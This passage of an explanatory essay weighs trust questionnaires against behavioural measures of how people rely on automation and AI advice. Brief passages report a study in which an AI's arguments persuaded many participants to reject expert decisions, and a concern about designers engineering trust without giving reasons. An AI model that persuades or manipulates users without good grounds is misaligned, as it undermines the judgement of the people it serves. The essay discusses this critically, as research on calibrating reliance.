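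Dr Lund's answer is also a problem for selectivity. Whether his score of 3 is too low depends on the definition of trust, as with the nurse who moved to a more dangerous ward. But under any definition, the manager would be foolish to try to talk him out of his caution.

A fifth doctor might answer 3 and need no remedy. She trusts the system with typed letters, the only kind it was built for, and distrusts it with handwritten ones. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that this mix of trust and distrust is appropriate for someone who understands what a system can and cannot do.

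The source of a person's trust can also affect how they act on it. In an experiment in which 32 people worked with a swarm of drones, trust based on the swarm's reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections of its recommendations, while trust based on seeing how the swarm worked was associated with more. A measure of only how much these people trusted the swarm would not have shown this difference.

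### Whether subscales can find the cause

Defenders of trust questionnaires have a good answer to the case of the four doctors, which is to report a separate score for each subscale. A subscale is a group of items about one topic. The Trust in Automation questionnaire used in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) has separate subscales for reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, and the intentions of the developers. Dr Hale should score low on the first subscale, Dr Ito on the second and Dr Khan on the third.

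None of those three subscales fits Dr Lund, but *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a questionnaire with a subscale for perceived risk, which does. Its other three subscales cover competence, emotional trust, and benevolence and integrity together. It doesn't measure understanding, so no subscale would fit Dr Ito. A practice would have to combine the two questionnaires to tell all four doctors apart.

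Subscales are useful only if people's answers distinguish between them. The four subscales of the generative AI questionnaire passed a standard test of this, which estimates how closely each pair would correlate without measurement noise. All the estimates were below 0.70, and a value of 1 would mean that the two subscales were indistinguishable.

The result was worse in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which used an eleven-item scale intended to measure benevolence, integrity and competence. The estimated correlation between benevolence and integrity was 0.966, so the researchers used two scores instead of three, one for competence and one for benevolence and integrity combined. Two scores would still distinguish Dr Hale from Dr Khan, but they could not show whether Dr Khan thinks the vendor is dishonest or merely indifferent to her patients.

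General impressions can also spread from one subscale to another, which psychologists call a halo effect. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* reports that one of its two scores for how well an AI's values seem to match the user's had a correlation of 0.671 with ratings of the AI's reliability and competence. An AI could easily have good values without performing well, or the reverse. People may have met systems that had both, or they may have liked the AI and rated everything about it highly. If Dr Khan's suspicion of the vendor makes her doubt the summaries too, she will score low on two subscales, and the manager may waste money on testing the software.

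Subscales make a trust questionnaire more diagnostic, but a low subscale score indicates only a possible cause of low trust. Dr Hale may not understand well how the system works, and score low for it, without this affecting her trust.

### What mediation studies show

Another defence of trust scores is that they help explain why people rely more on better machines. The evidence comes from mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third.

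Suppose a bank tests two versions of a fraud alarm and assigns its staff to them at random. One version is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Measure the total effect.** Staff act on 75 per cent of the alerts from the better version and 50 per cent from the worse one, a difference of 25 percentage points.
2. **Measure the effect on trust.** Average trust is 70 out of 100 with the better version and 50 with the worse one, a difference of 20 points.
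3. **Relate trust to behaviour while holding the version constant.** Among staff with the same version, each extra point of trust goes with acting on 0.5 percentage points more alerts.
4. **Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3.** The indirect effect, the part that seems to pass through trust, is 20 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. The other 15 are the direct effect.

Trust would seem to carry 40 per cent of the effect of reliability. Researchers call this partial mediation.

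Chancey and colleagues used this method in their flight experiment. They separated false alarms from misses, and compliance with the alarm from "reliance", which alarm researchers use in a narrower sense than usual to mean carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. False alarms affected compliance, partly through trust. Misses affected reliance, but the evidence favoured the view that trust played no part in that effect.

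The participants rated the system's performance, process and purpose separately, and the results don't entirely favour subscales. In the high-risk group, ratings of purpose partly mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, yet an operator can learn very little from false alarms about why designers built a system. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* reports that the ratings mediated the effects in sequence, beginning with performance. A fault in what the system did therefore seems to have affected people's opinion of what it was for. An engineer who saw only a low purpose score might have tried to explain the system's purpose better instead of reducing false alarms.

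False alarms had no overall effect on what people did when the alarm was silent, yet they appeared to affect that behaviour indirectly, through ratings of process. This can happen if some other influence cancels the one that passes through trust. But each combination of risk level and error type had only about 22 people, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

Other mediation studies have mixed results. In a drone-swarm experiment, also with 32 people, trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often people followed the swarm's recommendations. Higher reliability led people to accept more good recommendations but to reject fewer bad ones. *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2015) tested 44 people on a flight task similar to Chancey's. It found that trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with an alarm system, but not the effect on how fast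 they reacted.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) illustrates why step 3 alone is not enough. Participants talked to an AI about a decision that experts had made, and between 38 and 44 per cent in each group switched from approving of the decision to rejecting it. Those who thought the AI more competent were more likely to switch. The experimenters varied the AI's warmth and how far it tailored its arguments, but the study found no evidence that either had any effect through trust.

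### Why mediation doesn't prove that trust causes reliance

Step 3 is the weak point in a mediation study. The bank assigned the two versions at random, so, apart from chance, the versions must have caused the average differences in steps 1 and 2. But trust wasn't assigned at random. Staff with the same version trusted it to different degrees for their own reasons, and those reasons may also have affected what they did.

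Suppose half the staff using each version work for a manager who likes the alarm. She praises it, which raises their trust ratings by 20 points, and tells them to follow it, which makes them act on 10 percentage points more alerts. Trust has no effect on anyone's behaviour. Among staff with the same version, those with 20 more points of trust still act on 10 percentage points more alerts, or 0.5 percentage points for each point of trust. Step 4 then gives an indirect effect of 10 percentage points, as before, but the true indirect effect is zero.

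Ratings that staff give at the end of the day may also reflect what they have just done. *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* reduced this problem by measuring trust halfway through the session, since what people do in the second half cannot have caused a rating they have already given. But this doesn't remove the influence of the manager, who affects both halves, or of any habits in the first half that shaped both people's ratings and what they did later.

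A better experiment would change only people's trust, which is very hard to do. The experiment in Patton's review that changed only people's beliefs about reliability came close, but someone who thinks trust is just an estimate of success could say that the estimate alone explains the results.

Mediation studies give some support to trust scores, because meaningless ratings would not keep correlating with both the quality of a machine and how people use it. But these studies don't help with diagnosis. A bank could know for certain that trust mediates 40 per cent of the effect of reliability on use and still not know why a particular employee rated their trust at 3.

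### The dispute over folk models

Suppose an investigator reports that the crew of the Royal Majesty failed to check the ship's navigation system because they overtrusted it. If her only evidence that they overtrusted it is that they failed to check it, she has restated what happened in psychological terms without explaining it.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, accused their field of relying on folk models, which are everyday ideas that researchers use as if they were scientific explanations. Their main example was the complacency that automation is supposed to produce in operators. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that researchers apply them to situations they were never meant for. They wanted the field to pay less attention to uncertain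 states of mind and more to how people perform.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the constructs of trust, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that many experiments support all three, that researchers can measure them separately from performance, and that evidence could disprove claims about them.

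The critics are right that relabelling is common in practice. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological constructs in driving automation*, reviewed 43 articles and listed the terms researchers had used for each construct. Under complacency they put both "reliance" and "misplaced trust/overtrust". If one word can mean both a behaviour and its supposed cause, it is very easy to offer the behaviour as its own explanation. The habit continues in AI research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that some researchers use "demonstrated trust" to mean adopting an AI's advice, although it recommends treating reliance as a separate behavioural construct.

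The charge fails when researchers ask people about their trust and record their behaviour separately. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed, for example, had little trust in AI but relied on it a great deal. However, Parasuraman and colleagues weaken their case by including behaviour among the ways to measure the constructs. A researcher who measures trust by how often people use a machine, and then uses that trust to explain how often they use it, is reasoning in a circle, as the investigator of the Royal Majesty did.

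The defenders have the better argument on whether evidence could disprove claims about trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) predicted that people with high trust would accept an AI's advice too often and people with low trust would reject it too often. It compared each decision with the trust score the person had given after the previous one, so the score was not simply a description of the behaviour it was meant to predict. Both predictions held. Trust correlated at 0.50 to 0.78 with excessive acceptance and at −0.74 to −0.90 with excessive rejection.

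Those correlations are much higher than the 0.15 in Patton's review mainly because they compare averages. The researchers grouped decisions by trust level and averaged people's behaviour at each level, which removes most of the differences between individuals. If people who answer 8 accept 60 per cent of the advice on average and people who answer 4 accept 50 per cent, the averages can form a neat line even though individuals at both levels accept anything from none of it to all of it. The predictions could still have failed despite the averaging, which is enough to answer the criticism.

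Chancey and colleagues predicted that trust would mediate the effect of false alarms on compliance but not the effect of misses, and the results supported both parts. Lee and See's looser claim that trust guides reliance without fully determining it is almost impossible to disprove, because correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 would both be consistent with it. Claims about trust can be disproved only when researchers state in advance where trust should matter and where it should not.

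The criticism that ideas are stretched too far also has some merit. Much of the theory of trust in automation came from simulated plants, where operators reported less trust in worse machines. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an experiment in which pilots used a system that highlighted important data. The system's reliability affected the outcome of the experiment but had no measurable effect on the pilots' reported trust, perhaps because they already knew that the system might be wrong and its errors taught them nothing new. Reported trust therefore could not have mediated the effect of reliability in this experiment, though it may have done so in a simulated pasteurising plant.

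The critics' demand for smaller parts has proved reasonable, and researchers who study such constructs have partly met it. Lee and See, for example, divide the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. This improves on the label alone because an investigator can ask what the operator was attending to, and what else was competing for that attention, without first deciding that the operator was complacent.

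The choice of label also affects who gets the blame. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a warning from Moray and Inagaki (2000) that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor design. "Overtrust" can do the same, because an investigator who uses it about a crew whose trust nobody measured may recommend more training and leave a misleading display on the bridge uncorrected.

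## What can be measured instead of trust, or beside it

Bolton wants researchers to measure a machine's reliability, transparency and usability instead of people's trust in it. An investigator applying this advice to the Royal Majesty would start with the display on the bridge rather than the crew's attitudes.

### Bolton's three replacements

Measures of reliability, transparency and usability are better than trust for diagnosing faults because each can point to something an engineer could repair. In the example of the four doctors, Dr Hale's wrong drug doses are a reliability fault, and Dr Ito's difficulty in tracing a summary back to the letter is a transparency fault. But none of the three measures would detect the possible sale of patients' data, which worried Dr Khan.

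Reliability is the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers can count errors without asking anyone's opinion. But a single figure can be misleading if a system works well on dry roads and badly in snow. Transparency has no obvious unit, but researchers can test whether people can predict what a system will do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, mention a 2018 experiment on whether people can learn to predict an AI's behaviour. Usability partly depends on how long a task takes and how many mistakes people make, but researchers often measure it with questionnaires, which can have the same weaknesses as trust scales.

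A larger problem is that these measures mainly describe the machine. The controllers in the paper mills could have scored well on reliability while the operators left them switched off. Researchers who give up trust scores therefore also need to measure what people do.

### Whether designers should try to produce trust

Bolton also has an ethical objection to making trust a design goal. Organisations keep people in automated systems for their judgement. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, is there to notice when the routing software chooses a flooded road. If designers increase her trust so that she accepts the software's routes more readily, they weaken the judgement she was hired for. Giving the software a friendlier voice usually costs less than improving its routes, and Bolton adds that engineering trust can serve organisations that want people to adopt a system without making it reliable.

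Defenders of trust research reply that calibrating trust differs from raising it. Lee and See wanted people's trust to match what a machine can do, so a dispatcher who never questions the machine's routes would need to trust it less. Similarly, *Trustworthy FinAInce* recommends that designers of financial AI help people assess the reasoning, risks and origin of advice instead of just making it look more trustworthy.

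The defenders are right about the theory, but Bolton's worry applies to much of the practice. Schemmer and colleagues report that earlier research on AI advice mostly tried to get people to accept as much of it as possible, and used terms such as trust, compliance and acceptance for this goal. They also point out that when an adviser earns a bonus from certain products, its designers have no reason to help customers tell good advice from bad. They think this matters less now that many AI advisers are meant to improve the user's own decisions. That may be true of a tool that a hospital orders for its doctors, but the designers of an investment app that earns commission still have an incentive to maximise acceptance.

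Even calibrating trust can bypass a person's judgement. Suppose the routing software is right 95 per cent of the time, but the dispatcher thinks it is right only 80 per cent of the time. Its designers could show her its record in different weather, or they could make its voice warmer until her estimate rose to 95. Either method would calibrate her trust, but only the record would help her decide which routes to question. Bolton's objection is therefore strongest against methods that change trust without giving people reasons, even if they bring it to the right level.

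### Compliance and narrow reliance

Some alarm researchers measure two kinds of behaviour, compliance and reliance, instead of a single level of trust. Compliance is acting on an alarm that sounds. Reliance, in the narrow sense, is taking no action because the alarm is silent. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

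Two alarms can be equally accurate and still deserve different responses. Suppose a water company tests two leak detectors for 100 hours each, with a leak in 20 of those hours:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks detected | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 0 |
| Hours in which it was right | 90 | 90 |
| Chance of a leak when it sounds | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% |
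| Chance of no leak when it is silent | 70 ÷ 70 = 100% | 80 ÷ 90 = 89% |

An engineer can safely ignore the pipes while detector A is silent, but should expect one in three of its alarms to be false. With detector B, she should act on every alarm and still inspect the pipes when it is silent. If she rated her trust in both detectors at 5 out of 7, the ratings would not show whether she knew to respond to them differently.

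In Meyer's analysis of ideal behaviour, compliance depends only on how often an alarm is right when it sounds, and narrow reliance depends only on how often it is right when silent. False alarms should therefore mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce narrow reliance.

In Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance in the narrow sense are "relatively independent of each other".

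In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where pilots looked while they flew with no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was 60 per cent reliable and tended towards either false alarms or misses. Misses affected other tasks because pilots who could not rely on the aid to report a problem had to watch the gauges themselves, which took their attention away from the rest of the mission.

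Later researchers have described the 2006 results differently, saying that misses affected only narrow reliance but false alarms reduced both responses. Some other experiments have found that each kind of error affects both, possibly because people form a general opinion of an alarm. An engineer who is tired of false alarms may also stop assuming that silence means there is no leak, even if the alarm has never missed one. If so, explaining the behaviour still requires something like trust, even after the behaviour is split in two.

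Compliance does not always fall in proportion to the number of false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment with false alarms in which people ignored the warnings whether the system's reliability was high or low. It also cites a simulator study in which false alarms were useful because drivers who had learned to ignore a poor system were less affected when it missed a critical event.

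*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues that compliance and narrow reliance are valuable for prediction because researchers can observe them without guessing at a state of mind. But it acknowledges that too much or too little of either can be a sign of misuse or disuse. An engineer who ignores half of her alarms might be neglecting a good detector or sensibly discounting a bad one.

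Raw counts also include habits unrelated to the alarm. A cautious inspector rejects many products even without an alarm. In the product-sorting experiment described earlier, Wiczorek and Meyer therefore recorded each student's threshold for calling a product faulty without help. They measured compliance by how far a red signal shifted that threshold, and narrow reliance by how far a green signal shifted it.

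### Scoring the response to right and wrong advice

For AI systems that give advice, the simplest behavioural score is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that agreement doesn't separate people who changed their answer because of the advice from people who already had the same answer. They instead ask each person for an answer first, then show the advice and let the person revise the answer.

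They calculate two scores, using only the decisions in which the advice contradicts the first answer:

*Relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

*Relative self-reliance* = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose two vets, Rosa and Tom, each examine 100 X-rays for fractures with an AI system:

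| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 16 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 10 |

Both vets end up agreeing with the AI on 80 X-rays, but their reliance scores differ. Rosa's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8, while Tom's are both 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Rosa gets 82 X-rays right and Tom gets 70, which is no better than he or the AI would have done alone. Schemmer and colleagues say that a person has achieved appropriate reliance only if they do better with the advice than either they or the AI would alone, so only Rosa meets their standard.

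Either score can be misleading on its own. A vet who always ignored the AI would score 0 for relative AI reliance and 1 for relative self-reliance, and a vet who always followed it would score 1 and 0. Tom could have got his scores by tossing a coin whenever he and the AI disagreed. In all these cases the scores add up to 1. Only a total above 1 shows that someone follows right advice more often than wrong advice.

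Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores in an experiment in which 199 people decided whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. For people who saw the advice without an explanation, average relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the second figure as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. But the two scores add up to only 1.01, because people mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was wrong (about 72 per cent of the time) or right (70 per cent).

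A second group saw the same advice, with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. Its scores were 0.39 and 0.69, a total of 1.08, which suggests a slightly better ability to tell right advice from wrong. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline statistically significant. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so measuring trust alone would not have shown this possible improvement.

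Across the experiment, people with more trust tended to score slightly higher on relative AI reliance and slightly lower on relative self-reliance, meaning they followed more of the AI's advice both when it was right and when it was wrong. An organisation that raised its staff's trust could therefore expect some decisions to improve and others to get worse.

A single overall score can rise because people accept more advice, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements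 and people accept its advice in ten more of those cases, regardless of whether it is right, they gain on average eight right answers and lose two, which raises the overall score by six points.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted features, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. A designer would have to decide whether it is worse for people to reject correct advice or to follow wrong advice.

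Asking people for a first answer changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may stick to an answer they have already given, which could partly explain the low figure of 0.30. In many workplaces, people also don't have time to answer twice. A vet who normally sees the AI's verdict together with the X-ray may behave quite differently from Rosa.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

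These scores don't require a definition of trust, but they depend on what counts as appropriate reliance. In their April 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's power over people's decisions does good or harm.

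The three views give different names to the same decisions, as Rosa's results show:

| What happened | Rosa | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She corrected a mistake after right advice | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| She kept a mistake despite right advice | 4 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
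| She kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| She gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| She and the AI were both wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| She and the AI were both right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

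Rosa's rate of over-reliance depends on how researchers define over-reliance. In the traditional view, the rate is 47 per cent, because she ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 14 of the 30 cases in which it was wrong. If researchers count only the cases in which the AI changed her mind, the rate is 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent. A formula in the review's appendix divides those four cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 10 per cent. In the dominance view, over-reliance can be beneficial.

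Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not settled on its metrics. Of the 22 experiments, sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen over-reliance and ten relative AI reliance. The evidence behind these metrics is also narrow, because 20 of the experiments used lay people or online workers instead of experts in the task. Researchers also disagree about how existing metrics are defined. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) criticise Schemmer's "appropriateness of reliance" for taking only the values 0 and 1, but Schemmer and colleagues define it as two scores that can each take any value between 0 and 1.

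Campagner and colleagues show why agreement is not enough. They analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81 per cent of the time, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely. For MRI scans, the odds of a clinician keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice from the AI were about seven times the odds of correcting it.

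Researchers also disagree about what people could reasonably have done. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish errors that follow a pattern from random ones that nobody can detect. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is right more often than the person, the best policy is to follow it every time. But a person who did so would get the worst possible score, zero, for relative self-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people with the best result that anyone could get by combining their own predictions with the AI's. This is fairer to someone who misses an undetectable error, but researchers must first work out what that best result is.

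Appropriate reliance therefore has a definition problem much like the one critics found in trust, but it is easier to solve because the disputes are largely about how to count observable decisions. If a paper reports how often each combination of first answer, advice and final answer occurred, readers can calculate whichever score they prefer, whereas they cannot convert a score from one trust questionnaire into a score from another in this way.

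### What behaviour cannot show

When people have never used a system, the only behaviour researchers can measure is that they don't use it. A farmer who doesn't use an irrigation computer may distrust it, find it too expensive or never have heard of it. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart by counting users.

Records of actual use have a similar gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and AI chatbots. About 369,000 contained a reply to a claim or recommendation that the person could have checked. In 28.7 per cent of these, the person asked for support or disputed the answer. Biswas and Lin label the rest "accepting", but warn that this means only that the person carried on without a visible objection. A person who looked the answer up elsewhere and found it correct would look the same as one who accepted it without checking.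 The analysis also includes only answers that received a reply, so it misses people who ended the conversation because they found the answer absurd.

How people use a system doesn't show whether they would choose to use it. A nurse who is required to follow a dosing system has the same record of use as a colleague who admires it. People may also check a system more because they trust it less or because the stakes are higher.

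The formulas for appropriate reliance need a correct answer, so they can't be used on questions that have none. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his mother into a care home, and changes his mind after reading its reply. Researchers can record the change, but they can't count it as a corrected mistake or an abandoned right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that inconsistent AI advice can still sway people's moral judgements, and that someone who doubts a system may follow its advice anyway. It therefore studies which AI advisers people choose when the advisers' decisions and reasons match their own to different degrees. Raees and Papangelis see a related gap for generative AI in general, because output such as a draft letter can be partly right, or good enough for one reader but not another.

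### When to ask about trust

A trust question is most useful when behaviour is missing or uninformative. Before a hospital introduces a dosing system, it can ask nurses whether they would trust it and why. If use is compulsory, managers can take low ratings as a warning that many nurses would stop using the system as soon as they had a choice. The man with the difficult decision about his mother can say whether he trusted the chatbot's motives, even though nobody can judge whether his decision was right.

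Trust ratings may also be useful for deciding when a system should offer more information. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing people an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their trust is low. Doubtful people should then reject good advice less often, and they should read the explanation more critically than people who already trust the AI. Bolton might fairly object to an assistant that gives people more arguments for its answer whenever they doubt it. The proposal partly addresses this objection because its measure of success is the accuracy of people's decisions, not how much their trust rises.

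A trust score is of little use to other people without some facts about how researchers obtained it. A study that reports one should also report:

- the definition of trust and the exact wording of the questions;
- which function people rated, in what conditions and after how much use;
- whether they were free not to use the system;
- their self-confidence and perceived risk, as separate ratings;
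- how accurate the system was on the same tasks;
- what people did, including their first answers where the task allows it.

The last two items can change what a manager does with a rating. If Tom rated his trust in the X-ray system at 6 out of 7 and Rosa rated hers at 4, their employer might offer Rosa training to make her more comfortable with it. But the record of their decisions shows that Tom is the one who needs help, because he follows the AI just as often when it is wrong as when it is right.
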